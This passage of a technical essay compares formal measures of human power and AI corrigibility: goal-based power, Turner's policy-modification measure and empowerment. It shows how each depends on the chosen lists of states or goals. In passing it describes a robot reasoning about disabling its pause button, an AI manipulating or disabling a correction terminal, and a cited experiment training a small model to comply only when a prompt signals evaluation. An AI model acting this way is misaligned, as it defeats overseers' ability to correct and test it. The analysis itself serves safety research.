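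The formula for I has more justification. Under the neutrality axiom, power depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. Other axioms require that I be continuous and increase with every capability, and that a goal with the same capability in two states not affect which state ranks higher. A classical theorem from economics then implies that I has the form F(sum of f(C)), where f and F are both increasing. A further axiom, that adding an unattainable goal changes nothing, gives f(0) = 0.

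Two of these axioms make the score depend on how finely someone divides the goals. Adding a goal that the person cannot attain leaves I unchanged, and raising the person's capability for that goal from zero must increase I. So adding any goal the person has some chance of attaining increases I, even if it differs from an existing goal only in the position of a speck of dust. Neutrality makes the new goal count as much as any other goal for which the person has the same capability.

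Under the Pigou–Dalton principle from the economics of inequality, moving income from a richer person to a poorer one improves a distribution. Heitzig and Potham's reliability preference requires the opposite for goals: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This makes f convex, meaning that it rises ever more steeply. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), justifies the preference on the grounds that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes should have more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. If the tosses have four different results, the sum inside the logarithm is 4 × (1/2)^ζ, which equals 2 at ζ = 1 and is smaller at any higher ζ. The two certain outcomes give 2 at every ζ.

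The next requirement is that multiplying every capability by the same factor, as a common delay would, never changes which of two states ranks higher. Only positive powers, negative powers and logarithms meet this requirement, and only positive powers are defined at zero. So f(C) is proportional to C^ζ, and convexity makes ζ greater than 1.

The logarithm makes power add across independent games. Suppose a person plays two games that don't affect each other, and every goal combines a goal in one game with a goal in the other. The person's capability for a combined goal is the product of their capabilities for its two parts, so the sum over combined goals is the product of the two games' separate sums. For power to add, F has to turn products into sums, as a logarithm does. A person who can reach any of two goals in one game and any of three in the other has log2(2) + log2(3) = log2(6) bits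 of power.

Additivity also means that adding the same detail to every outcome doesn't change the ranking of positions. Suppose dust settles in one of n equally likely patterns after every possible outcome, and the goals record the pattern. The dust then acts as a separate game and shifts every position's score by the same (1 − ζ) × log2(n) bits. If the person can always choose among m patterns instead, every score rises by log2(m) bits. The ranking can change when the list describes some outcomes in more detail than others.

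### The exponent and the link to empowerment

The axioms allow any ζ above 1, and Heitzig and Potham argue for 2 by considering three extreme cases in which the goals divide the possible results into k groups. A person who can bring about a result in any group for certain has log2(k) bits of power. A person who gets the same result whatever they do has 0 bits. If each group comes up with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) × log2(k). They suggest that in this last case "nature" has all the power and the person has none, so the score should be as far below zero as the all-powerful person's is above it, which requires ζ = 2.

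The symmetry depends on negative scores, which the coverage condition rules out. Under coverage, the person's present state belongs to some goal. The capability for that goal is 1, so the sum is at least 1 and the score can't be negative. The argument therefore works only if G leaves out the person's present state and contains only goals about final results. The paper also mentions that ζ = 2 is closely connected to collision entropy, which measures how unlikely two independent draws are to give the same result. For someone with no influence over the result, the score at ζ = 2 is exactly minus the collision entropy, so it falls whenever the list of goals gets finer, even though the person had no power to begin with.

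When a fully rational person makes a single choice and there is one goal for each final result, individual power at ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment, the capacity of the channel from actions to observations. (This setting also breaks the coverage condition, as the authors acknowledge.) Individual power is then log2(Z), where Z is found by taking the highest probability that any action gives each result and adding these up. Dividing each of these highest probabilities by Z gives a distribution q. No action makes any result more than Z times as likely as q does, so the average evidence that an action's results provide against q is at most log2(Z) bits, and the capacity cannot exceed log2(Z) either.

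Individual power and capacity can differ widely. Suppose a person has two buttons, and each produces its own result 90% of the time and the other button's result 10% of the time. Then Z is 1.8 and individual power is about 0.85 bits, but the capacity is only 0.53 bits.

For higher values of ζ, Heitzig and Potham prove a similar bound with a penalty for randomness:

I ≥ max over p(a) of [mutual information − (ζ − 1) × H(s|a)],

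where H(s|a) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the result once the action is known. The bound fails if the person makes mistakes, because I takes the mistakes into account and capacity doesn't. For choices over several steps, the authors only conjecture that something similar holds.

### The two doors with goals

We again use the final results as the goals, ignore discounting, and assume that the person makes no mistakes. Behind the right door, the person can reach either R1 or R2 with certainty, so they have log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Behind the left door, they can reach only L, so they have log2(1) = 0 bits.

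Suppose a draught leaves one of two equally likely patterns of dust whenever the person takes R1, and the list includes a goal for each pattern. Each of these goals has a capability of 1/2. At ζ = 2 the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5, so the score falls to log2(1.5), about 0.585 bits. At ζ = 1 the sum is still 2, so the score doesn't change.

| Goals behind the right door | Power at ζ = 1 | Power at ζ = 2 |
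|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Chance splits R1 in two | 1 bit | 0.585 bits |
| Chance splits R1 and R2 in two | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Chance splits R1 and R2 in three | 1 bit | −0.585 bits |
| The person picks between two variants of R1 | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits |

At ζ = 2, when both results are split in two, the person behind the right door, who has a real choice, scores the same as the person behind the left door, who has none. When both are split in three, the right door scores lower than the left. The bound for ζ = 2 helps to explain why. When chance splits only R1, someone who takes R1 one time in three has 0.918 bits of mutual information. Subtracting a penalty of 1/3 of a bit for the draught leaves 0.585 bits. The draught takes no option away, but the penalty counts it like any other uncertainty about the result.

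Reliability preference therefore conflicts with invariance under random refinement. An even split by chance leaves the score unchanged only when the exponent ζ is 1, and the axiom excludes that value. The axiom is reasonable when a coin toss decides between a cure and a placebo, but the formula treats a toss that decides between two patterns of dust the same way.

Sharing a result's weight among its variants cancels the effect of the dust on a weighted count of reachable states, but here it preserves the score only if the person picks the variant. If chance picks, each variant's share is multiplied by a probability raised to the power ζ, so the total falls. No fixed positive weights preserve the score in both cases. Merging the variants into the single goal {R1 with pattern 1, R1 with pattern 2} preserves it at any ζ, but someone again has to decide that the pattern doesn't matter.

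The measure also depends on how often the person makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham show that a robot using their measure would offer people a limited number of options, because a long menu leads to more errors. In their example, each option fulfils a different goal, and a person picks the right one out of k with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer errors. The measure is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or 19 if β = 3 and ζ = 2. This makes sense for menus, but the same formula applies to dust patterns. With these values, the right door scores 0.86 bits. The left door scores 0 with one pattern, 1.31 with three and 2.40 with 19. From 183 patterns on, it scores less than the right door again, and with a thousand it scores −1.36 bits, which is less than it scored with one.

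### What a robot would do with the scores

The distortions matter more once a robot acts on the scores. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining different people's power gives the most weight to those with the least. If its inequality parameter ξ is 1 and one person's power falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to one other person who started at 1 bit can make up for the loss.

Suppose Ann and Ben can each choose between two results, and whichever they choose is sure to happen, but the goals listed for Ben also specify how a coin lands afterwards. At ζ = 2, Ann has 1 bit of power and Ben has 0. A robot that could either prevent Ben's coin toss or give Ann a vast range of new options would prevent the toss.

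The list of goals also affects whether the robot lets people pause it. In one of the authors' examples, the robot can enable or disable its own pause button, and the person has d fewer bits of power while the robot is paused and not helping. The possible goals include having the robot paused and having it running, so an enabled button is worth one bit. When the person has a lot of power in either case, the robot prefers an enabled pause button to none roughly if

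p × γ × d < 1,

where p is the probability that the person presses the button at any opportunity and γ is the robot's own discount factor. If the goals didn't mention whether the robot was paused, the button would add nothing to the person's power and pausing would still cost d bits, so the robot would have reason to disable it. If the list distinguished four settings of the button instead of two, the button would be worth two bits and the robot would accept about twice the risk of being paused. The condition measures the value of human control in units that depend on how finely someone described the button.

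### From chosen goals back to states

The 2025 paper uses the same basic formula for individual power but restricts the goals differently. No state in a goal may be reachable from another state in the same goal, so that nobody collects the reward for one goal twice. The 2026 recursion doesn't need this rule because it stops when the person first attains the goal. The 2025 paper also requires every complete course of events to fulfil at least one goal, and Heitzig and Potham suggested dividing the final states into non-overlapping groups. They considered making each final state its own goal, but rejected the idea in a footnote as too specific for complex environments and warned that such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements".

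The experiment used coarser goals. A robot and a person shared a small grid, and a locked door separated the person from part of it. Each open cell was a possible goal, and reaching it counted as the same goal wherever the robot and the key were. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about which cell the person wanted. The number of goals still depended on how the designers drew the grid. If they had made the cells behind the door half as wide and half as tall, there would have been four times as many goals there, and more to gain by opening the door.

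The main text of the 2026 paper keeps G as a separate ingredient. According to its conclusion, poor choices of goals or of the world model's level of detail could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and wishful thinking. A robot that helps build its own world model might raise everyone's score by describing their surroundings in more detail, without doing anything for them.

An appendix goes further. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge there that having to specify G invites error and manipulation, because some goals may come in many more variations than others, or be much broader. They propose deriving the goals from the state space. If no two paths in the model lead to the same state, so that the possible futures branch like a tree, every state becomes a goal. Suppose also that a person heading for a distant state plans one step at a time. Power then follows the recursion

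2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × (the sum, over next states s′, of Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)),

where Pr(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ when the person is trying to reach it. The 1 stands for the present state, which the person has already attained.

For the two doors, again ignoring discounting, each final result has 2^I = 1. The position inside the right door has 2^I = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so I = 1.585 bits, and the one inside the left door has 2^I = 1 + 1 = 2, so I = 1 bit. If the person can scuff the dust into m patterns, 2^I for the left door is 1 + m, which ties with the right door at two patterns and exceeds it at three or more, as it did when the measurer counted reachable states. Random dust can also reverse the ranking. At ζ = 2, if chance splits R1 and R2 into three variants each, the right door has 2^I = 1 + 6/9, so I = 0.737 bits, less than the left door's 1 bit.

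The appendix makes every state a goal, although the 2025 footnote rejected this kind of goal for final states. The sum inside the logarithm then adds up the reachability of each state on the state list, computed for the person's predicted behaviour and raised to the power ζ. The measure therefore depends on the state list again, where it had previously depended on the list of goals.

The derived goals also make the score depend on how the model divides time. Suppose a person has to walk down a corridor with no choice at any point. If the model divides the walk into seven steps, the person will certainly reach seven further states, so at the entrance 2^I is 8 and the person has 3 bits of power, nearly twice the right door's score. Discounting limits this effect only slightly. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the score approaches 5.65 bits as the corridor gets longer. If goals concerned only final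 results, the person's score would be 0 bits, or less with discounting.

If different paths can lead to the same state, the paper keeps the recursion but treats the goals as possible continuations of the person's history. A room that the person can enter by two corridors then counts twice.

The change also undermines one of the paper's results about behaviour. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under certain assumptions, a robot that can make binding promises will do so, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. One assumption is that no goal depends on whether the robot has made a promise. They also say that the model should represent different histories of promises as different states. If every state is a goal, the goals depend on promises, and the proof no longer applies.

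This approach still has two advantages. It makes computation easier, because the robot can work backwards from the final states without a separate calculation for every goal. It also leaves one fewer list to manipulate. Anyone who wanted to inflate a person's score would have to alter the world model, which the robot also uses to predict what will happen, so the distortion may show up as a bad prediction. That gives some protection against false states but very little against superfluous ones, since a model that tracks the dust correctly may predict just as well as one that leaves it out.

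Heitzig and Potham also mention a compromise in which the robot gradually learns what people want and replaces the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely people are to have each goal. Goals about dust would then count for little, because hardly anyone has them. But the robot would have to form beliefs about people's actual goals, which the measure was designed to avoid.

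## Power measured over policies

A person overseeing an AI system may care more about whether they can still change how it behaves than about what they can bring about now. AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), Turner measures one part of corrigibility with a number that depends on which policies a person could give the AI. The formula does not include outcomes or goals.

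### A channel between two policies

The model is a game with two players, a human and an AI. At each step both players act according to their policies, and the two actions together set the probabilities of the next state. Turner adds a modification rule, which takes a player's current policy, the state and both actions, and returns the policy the player will follow at the next step. The rule also applies to the human, since an AI can change people. Neither player controls the rule, which represents facts about the world, such as whether the AI has a keyboard and what happens when someone types on it.

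The score of an AI's policy at time t, looking ahead to a later time n, is

max over p(human policies) of I(human's policy at t; AI's policy at n),

with the current state and the AI's current policy held fixed. Like empowerment, this is a channel capacity, but the channel runs from the human's whole policy to the AI's whole policy instead of from actions to observations. The maximum covers only "cognitively accessible" human policies, meaning those that the person could think of and carry out.

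If each human policy reliably leads to one AI policy, the score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of AI policies the human can install. A human who can install any of eight policies scores 3 bits. The score is 0 if the AI ends up with the same policy whatever the human does, even if that policy is new. It is also 0 if the AI has a fixed policy of copying the human's movements, because the human affects the AI's actions but not its policy.

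### Painting a room

Turner illustrates the measure with a human and an AI who decide whether a room's walls should be red or blue. The walls start blue. Only the AI's action counts on the first turn, and both count after that. The human can attempt a colour, insist on one, or type any policy into a correction terminal. The AI can do nothing, switch the terminal on or off, persuade, manipulate, or force a colour.

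Forcing a colour overrides whatever the human does, including any attempt at correction, so an AI that always forces a colour, or disables the terminal on its first turn, gets the lowest score. Disabling the terminal takes effect one step later. If the human types in a new policy during that step, the AI adopts it, but nobody can correct the AI again.

Manipulation has a fixed chance of overriding the human. Suppose the human has one opportunity to install any of eight policies, including the AI's present one, and the AI's manipulation leaves the present policy in place with probability x. The capacity is then

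log2(1 + 7(1 − x)x^(x/(1 − x))).

This gives 1.46 bits at x = 0.5 and 0.35 bits at x = 0.9, compared with 3 bits without manipulation. At x = 0.5 the loss is slightly more than half, because an AI that keeps its old policy may have either overridden the human or done what the human asked.

Persuasion doesn't lower the score. In the model, it defeats people who try to paint the wall but not people who insist on a colour, and Turner assumes that people can follow policies that ignore persuasion. This matches the distinction he wants to preserve between true, unfiltered arguments, which leave people free to act on what they want, and manipulation, which produces the same choice whatever they want.

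The measure also gives sensible scores in other cases. An AI that kills or disables the human before any correction scores 0. If the human can change only one bit of the AI's policy per turn, the score starts low and rises as n increases. Turner notes that for almost every reward function defined on the states of the room, the best policy forces one colour or the other and so has the lowest score.

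### What the score leaves out

Mutual information doesn't depend on what the messages mean. Suppose whenever the human asks for a policy that goes left, the AI adopts one that goes right, and vice versa. Each request still produces its own policy, so the score is the same as for an obedient AI. Turner acknowledges this, and replies that the modification rule, which the AI doesn't control, determines whether such a reversal is possible.

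He also admits that the formula ignores any harm that comes with a correction. An AI could score highly even if it killed the human just before adopting the policy the human had asked for. Adding ways to change the AI that don't affect its decisions also raises the score.

Complete control over an agent's policy can come too late to prevent damage. In his thesis, Turner defines "perfect corrigibility" as a supervisor's ability to change the agent's policy to any other, and calls the definition optimistic. He then considers an agent that follows some policy for t steps and can always return to its starting state within k more. The supervisor can have the agent return and then switch it to the best policy for the true goal, so the mistake causes a delay of about t + k steps. If the agent can't return, changing its policy may not undo the damage, as when a robot has already broken a vase.

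### Counting policies

In Turner's formalism, a policy picks one of |A| actions in each of |S| states, so there are |A|^|S| possible policies. If the human can install any of them, the score is |S| × log2|A| bits.

Suppose a cleaning robot has two actions, sweep and wait, and three states: in an occupied room, in an empty room, or in its cupboard. It has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies, or 3 bits. If the cupboard state is split into four according to the pattern of dust on the cupboard floor, the robot has six states and 64 policies, or 6 bits. The person choosing the policy has gained only the ability to decide separately, for each dust pattern, whether the robot sweeps its cupboard.

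Such a split can reverse a ranking. Suppose one terminal lets the person set what the robot does in the two rooms, and another lets them set only what it does in the cupboard.

| What the person can set | Cupboard as one state | Cupboard as four states |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| The two rooms | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The cupboard | 1 bit | 4 bits |

This dependence is stronger than in the earlier measures. The ability to choose among 1,000 dust patterns gave 9.97 bits of empowerment, whereas the ability to program a response to each of 1,000 patterns gives 1,000 bits. It also doesn't matter who or what sets the pattern, because a policy needs an entry for every state on the list, including states that occur by chance or hardly ever. Empowerment, by contrast, stayed the same when a draught scattered the dust.

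The score increases only if the terminal accepts the extra policies. If the terminal has eight buttons that each install one policy, the score is 3 bits under either description, because each button's policy treats the four kinds of cupboard alike. The state list inflates the score when the designer also uses it to write the terminal's menu, as in the painting example, where the human has one action for each AI policy. We could determine from a physical description of the terminal how many programs a person can enter, but not how many of them are worth telling apart.

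Defining policies on histories instead of states replaces the state list with a list of observations. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011), which studies teams of agents that each see only part of their surroundings, gives the number of policies when each one assigns an action to every sequence of past actions and observations:

|A|^(1 + |A||O| + (|A||O|)² + … + (|A||O|)^(h − 1)),

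where |O| is the number of observations and h is the number of steps. With two actions, two observations and three steps, the exponent is 1 + 4 + 16 = 21, so there are about 2.1 million policies, worth 21 bits. Distinguishing four observations instead of two raises this to 73 bits.

### When two policies count as one

A natural repair is to count policies as the same if they produce the same behaviour. A robot that always waits on the first step will never face a history in which it swept first, so its instructions for that history make no difference. In the example with two observations, ignoring such instructions leaves 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decisions, and the score falls from 21 bits to 7. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) applies the same principle to worlds. It defines a world by the probabilities of its responses to given actions, so responses specified after impossible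 histories don't count. However, the repair removes only the instructions that a policy's own choices make irrelevant, so with four observations there are still 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 decisions.

Going further requires deciding what counts as the same behaviour. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), a paper on inferring an agent's goals from recorded behaviour, defines equivalence between policies relative to a freely chosen set of states and times. The robot's policies fall into four equivalence classes when compared only in the two rooms, and 64 when compared in all six states.

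Another standard counts policies as the same if an evaluator couldn't tell them apart. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies whether tests can show that a language model is safe. He calls two hypotheses about a model behaviourally equivalent under a test if they give the same probabilities to all the data the test could produce. The test can't distinguish them, but they may lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. To demonstrate this, he trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent contexts without the signal. If the measurer's list of histories includes only those with the signal, this policy and one that always complies count as the same.

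The measurer could instead compare the policies' outcomes. Suppose the robot meets each of its three situations once a day, all four dust patterns in the cupboard are equally likely, and an outcome records where the robot swept but not which pattern it found. The 64 policies then reduce to 20 rather than the original eight, because a policy can sweep the cupboard for none, one, two, three or all four of the patterns, which gives five different chances of sweeping it. The original policies either always swept the cupboard or never did. The score is log2(20), or 4.32 bits. If the person could install policies that choose at random, there would be infinitely many distinct policies and no upper limit on the score. Measuring the information that reaches the day's outcome, rather than the policy, would bring the score back to 3 bits, but the score would then measure power over outcomes and depend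 on the outcome list.

### Situations that never arise

Suppose two robots sweep in the same way all year. One would stop if someone pressed its stop button and the other would not, but nobody presses either button. The robots have the same history, visit the same states and produce the same outcomes. If the measurer treats their policies as one, being able to choose which robot to install doesn't count toward a person's power, although corrigibility is about this kind of choice. If the measurer counts every such difference between policies, the score also includes differences in how the robots would respond to dust patterns that will never form.

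tailcalled, a commenter on Turner's post, argues that an AI trying to maximise the score would exploit this. A change that matters might stop the AI from finding further ways to let the human change it, so it has reason to offer changes to irrelevant cases first, such as its reactions to states that never happen. Turner had anticipated part of the problem. His answer is to give the human every AI policy as an option, so that steering them towards a trivial subset would lower the score. But a human with every policy available is also the case in which the score grows in direct proportion to the number of states.

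*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) develops a standard for equivalence between environments that takes unrealised possibilities into account without depending on the number of states. In its example, an agent acts once, choosing between two actions that each have two possible results. In two of the environments, either result of one action can go with either result of the other, and these environments count as equivalent although one has more states. In another, a hidden starting state fixes both results together, so only two of the four combinations are possible, and it is not equivalent to the others. Nobody could notice this difference in a single run, because the agent takes only one of the actions.

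A standard of this kind, applied to policies, would separate the two robots, but it would also separate robots that respond differently to dust. Someone still has to choose which unrealised situations matter. A pressed stop button is an easy case, but an overseer would also want to know how the robot would respond to a forged order or a half-finished update, and the list has no obvious end.

### Good policies and bad ones

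Another commenter on *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* pointed out that there are many more ways for a policy to be bad than good, which they called an Anna Karenina issue after the novel's opening line about happy and unhappy families. Suppose there are 10^30 good policies and 10^50 bad ones. A person who can install any of the good policies but no others has about 100 bits, while a person who can install only the bad ones has about 166. Letting the second person install all the good policies as well would add roughly 10^−20 of a bit. The commenter suggested weighting changes by human utility or by how likely people are to want them, and thought that Turner's own test of non-obstruction came closer to what people care about.

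The human side of the channel is also disputed. tailcalled points out that the maximum can rest on human policies nobody would follow, so an AI could offer extensive control to anyone willing to enter its torture chamber. Restricting the formula to reasonable policies is difficult, because if the AI locks someone in a box with a computer that completely controls the AI, that person need only enter a password to have enormous influence. The other commenter proposed replacing the yes-or-no notion of accessibility with a scale based on the expected cost of finding a policy and switching to it. That would deal with the torture chamber, but it requires a utility function to measure the costs.

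Another objection is that the painting example treats manipulation as a built-in type of action. Outside a toy model, a designer would have to define manipulation, and an AI would be free to use any form of manipulation the definition missed. Turner replied that he was proposing a measurement, not a solution, and described it as only "a shard" of corrigibility. In the post, he also warns that having a smart AI optimise the score would be unsafe. These replies answer the objections about incentives, but the Anna Karenina objection applies even if nobody optimises anything, because the score ranks the person with only bad options higher.

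### Utilities over policies

If some policies matter more than others, the measurer could assign each one a utility. This doesn't help if the utilities are unrestricted. With independent uniform utilities, like the state rewards in POWER, the best of N installable policies has an average utility of N/(N + 1). That is 8/9 for the robot with one kind of cupboard and 64/65 for the robot with four.

Unrestricted utilities over policies also fit any behaviour. A machine that only wiggles its arm is a perfect maximiser if its policy has a utility of 1 and every other policy has a utility of 0. The same construction works for every possible policy, so knowing that an agent maximises some utility over policies does not help predict what it will do. Such a utility could even depend on a single number inside a neural network, regardless of what the network does.

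Participants in related forum discussions have proposed letting utility depend on a policy only through chosen features:

u(π) = r(φ(π)),

where φ lists the features of the policy π and r assigns a value to each list. If φ gives the distribution of states that the policy visits and r adds up their rewards, the result is the ordinary kind of goal that POWER averages over. A person then has power to the extent that the policies they can install differ in their features. Suppose someone can control every detail of how a robot twitches, but the twitching always has the same effect on the features. They can install a vast number of policies and have almost no power. The proposal is still a sketch, without a general theorem about which policies give access to more features.

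Features can also describe what a policy would do in situations that never arise. Suppose φ records whether the cleaning robot sweeps while someone is in the room and whether it would stop if someone pressed the button. There are four combinations, so a person who can install any policy has 2 bits of power, however many dust patterns the state list contains. The choice between the two robots whose buttons nobody presses now counts for 1 bit. But if the designer adds a feature for the robot's response to each of the four dust patterns, the score rises to 6 bits, so the result depends on how the designer chooses the features.

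## Power as channel capacity from actions to observations

A designer who lists features decides directly which differences count. Under an older proposal, a difference counts if the agent can cause it and then detect it with its own senses. Empowerment is the standard measure of this kind.

### Empowerment with and without feedback

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the most information an agent could send from its actuators to its own sensors by way of the environment. To keep the agent's usual behaviour out of the score, they suggest imagining its body with the controller removed. For a horizon of n steps, the formula is

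max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ),

where Oₙ is what the sensors register after the last action. Only the agent's own sensors matter. If the agent changes something that a better-equipped onlooker would notice but the agent can't, the change adds nothing to the score.

In this formula the agent picks its whole sequence of actions in advance, which matters if it could learn something useful on the way. Suppose the person behind the right door has two levers, one for each result. A coin toss decides which lever gives which result, and a lamp then shows how the coin fell. Someone who commits to a lever before the lamp comes on gets R1 half the time with either lever, so the formula gives 0 bits. After seeing the lamp, they could choose either result. Klyubin and colleagues can handle this by defining empowerment given a context, which is what the agent knows when it starts to act. If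 the measurement starts once the lamp is lit, the score is 1 bit. Knowing the context never lowers the average score.

Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis deals with feedback directly. It lets each action depend on earlier observations and replaces mutual information with directed information:

I(A → O) = sum over i of I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations gave. In the lever example, the lamp contributes 0 bits because the person's actions don't affect it, and the result contributes 1 bit.

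Ordinary mutual information would give the wrong answer when there is feedback, because it ignores the direction of influence. If someone taps the table after every flash of a random light, the taps match the flashes perfectly, but the directed information from taps to flashes is zero because the person has no influence on the light. The mutual information between two sequences is the sum of the directed information each way, a result known as a conservation law, and here all of it runs from the light to the person.

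### An interface without states

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) removes states from the model. It starts from an interface, a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, each with at least two members. An agent is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next action after each history of actions and observations, and an environment is any such rule for the next observation. Neither rule has to satisfy the Markov property. The paper also generalises directed information to run from any stretch of actions to any stretch of observations, such as from what a person does this morning to what they see next week.

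This makes the score independent of the state list. Dust that never affects an observation can't affect the score, because the model has no variable for it.

The same paper defines plasticity, the extent to which an agent's observations influence its actions, as the directed information from observations to actions. Swapping the two sets in the interface turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so her empowerment equals his plasticity.

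Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't have maximum empowerment and maximum plasticity over the same periods. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse keeps receiving information it can react to. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing it didn't cause. The sum of empowerment and plasticity can't exceed the smaller of two figures, one based on the number of possible observations and the other on the number of actions. Listing more observations and actions would therefore raise this limit even if the world stayed the same.

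The equality between plasticity and empowerment concerns the information that actually flows between one agent and one environment. A person who has decided to take R1 sends no information by taking it, since anyone who knew their policy could have predicted it. Their empowerment in this sense is zero, although they could have taken R2. To measure what someone could do, the measurer has to maximize this information over a set of possible agents, and so must decide which agents are possible. Abel and colleagues mention a robot's body shape and a limited computing budget as reasons to restrict the set.

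### The two doors with the lights off

Suppose that the person's final observation has two parts, the result O and the dust pattern D. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(A; O, D) = I(A; O) + I(A; D | O).

The last term is never negative, so sharper senses never lower capacity. It is zero if the dust gives no further information about the action to someone who knows the result, as when a draught sets the pattern. This is why random refinement leaves capacity unchanged. Listing two actions with the same effect separately doesn't change capacity either.

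A refinement that the person can control still raises the left door's score if they can see which pattern they have made. Partial control raises it by less. If there are two patterns and a draught replaces the person's pattern with a random one half the time, the intended pattern appears three times in four, and the left door scores 0.19 bits.

If the person can't see the dust, the gain disappears. But the same rule can also remove the right door's advantage:

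| What the person can perceive at the end | Left door, three patterns | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| The result and the dust | 1.585 bits | 1 bit |
| The result only | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The dust only | 1.585 bits | 0 bits |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the last row, the person behind the right door still decides between R1 and R2 but never finds out which one happened. Similarly, someone who makes a will decides who gets the house but won't be there to see it, so their capacity with respect to the house is zero. Capacity leaves out both invisible dust and invisible consequences because neither affects what the agent observes.

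Salge and colleagues describe a simulation that shows the effect on a grid with a box in the middle. An agent that can push the box but can't sense it has the same empowerment in every cell. If it can also sense the box, empowerment is higher near the box, even though its actions lead to the same states of the world as before. If the box is too heavy to push, it only gets in the way, so empowerment is lower around it whether or not the agent can sense it.

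When sensors are continuous, observations can't be listed and counted, and the amount of noise determines which ones are distinct. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* warns that if the noise is too small compared with the distances between successor states, all of them count as different and empowerment is close to its maximum everywhere. Choosing the noise level therefore influences the score in the same way as choosing how finely to divide the states.

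### Where the agent ends

An interface also needs a boundary between the agent and its environment. The swap between actions and observations shows that the formalism doesn't mark either side as the person. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. Their example, from the physicist Niels Bohr, is a stick that could count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. They cite earlier work by Nan Jiang showing that the optimal policy can change with the boundary.

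Capacity can also depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment, even when the physical system stays the same. Suppose the person behind the right door chooses between two buttons, but their hand shakes and hits the wrong one 10% of the time. If the actions are button presses, the tremor is part of the agent and the capacity is 1 bit. If the actions are the person's decisions, the tremor is part of the environment and the capacity is 0.53 bits.

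Abel and colleagues claim more broadly that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference. A frame specifies the system's boundary, which variables can count as causes of action, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Their claim about boundaries needs the least defence, since the tremor alone changes the score by almost half. They mention choosing whichever frame gives the best predictions or explanations, but leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. A frame that predicts the shaking hand well might well include the tremor as part of the person, while a doctor assessing how much control the patient has lost would treat it as an obstacle.

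### What a single horizon misses

Standard empowerment considers only one future moment. Turner and colleagues object that this can hide a real difference in control, and give two environments as an example. The environments are structured like two houses where a guest first has tea or coffee, then sits in the garden or the library. In the first house, tea drinkers always sit in the garden and coffee drinkers in the library. In the second, guests choose the drink and the place separately. In both houses, the guest can bring about either of two observations after one step, and either of two after two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit at each horizon. But only the second house lets a guest have tea in the library. POWER ranks the second house higher when rewards are independent and identically distributed and the agent gives some weight to both the near and the distant future.

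Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could handle such cases if it were defined as the capacity from actions to whole trajectories instead of single states. Directed information already includes every observation. It is 1 bit for the first house and 2 bits for the second. It also never falls as the horizon gets longer, so it doesn't alternate between odd and even horizons in their other counterexample.

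The drawback of this measure is that small repeated choices add up and can outweigh a single important one. A person who can switch a lamp on or off every second, and watch it, has 60 bits of power per minute, while someone making a single choice between two careers has 1 bit.

A long horizon causes a different problem for the standard formula, because an agent with enough time to reach any state from any other has the same empowerment everywhere. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) proposes adding up the capacities for many horizons, with less weight on the longer ones. The paper presents this as removing the need to find the right horizon for each environment, but someone still has to choose how quickly the weights fall.

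Both empowerment and POWER count options that a person has no realistic way of finding. Turner and colleagues describe two junctions with an astronomical number of actions. At the first, half the actions lead to one result and half to another. At the second, one action leads to one result, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. The capacity is 1 bit at the first junction and 1.585 bits at the second, and POWER also ranks the second higher. But an agent that hasn't discovered the two rare actions has a choice of results only at the first junction. Turner and colleagues fix this in POWER by replacing the optimal policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows about. One could similarly restrict capacity to actions whose effects the person knows.

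### The dispute over the state list

Salge and colleagues point out that an agent able to sense every action it had ever taken would have the same empowerment everywhere. Each sequence of actions would produce a different observation, so its empowerment would always be the logarithm of the number of sequences. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-knowing, all-powerful beings see no structure in the world.

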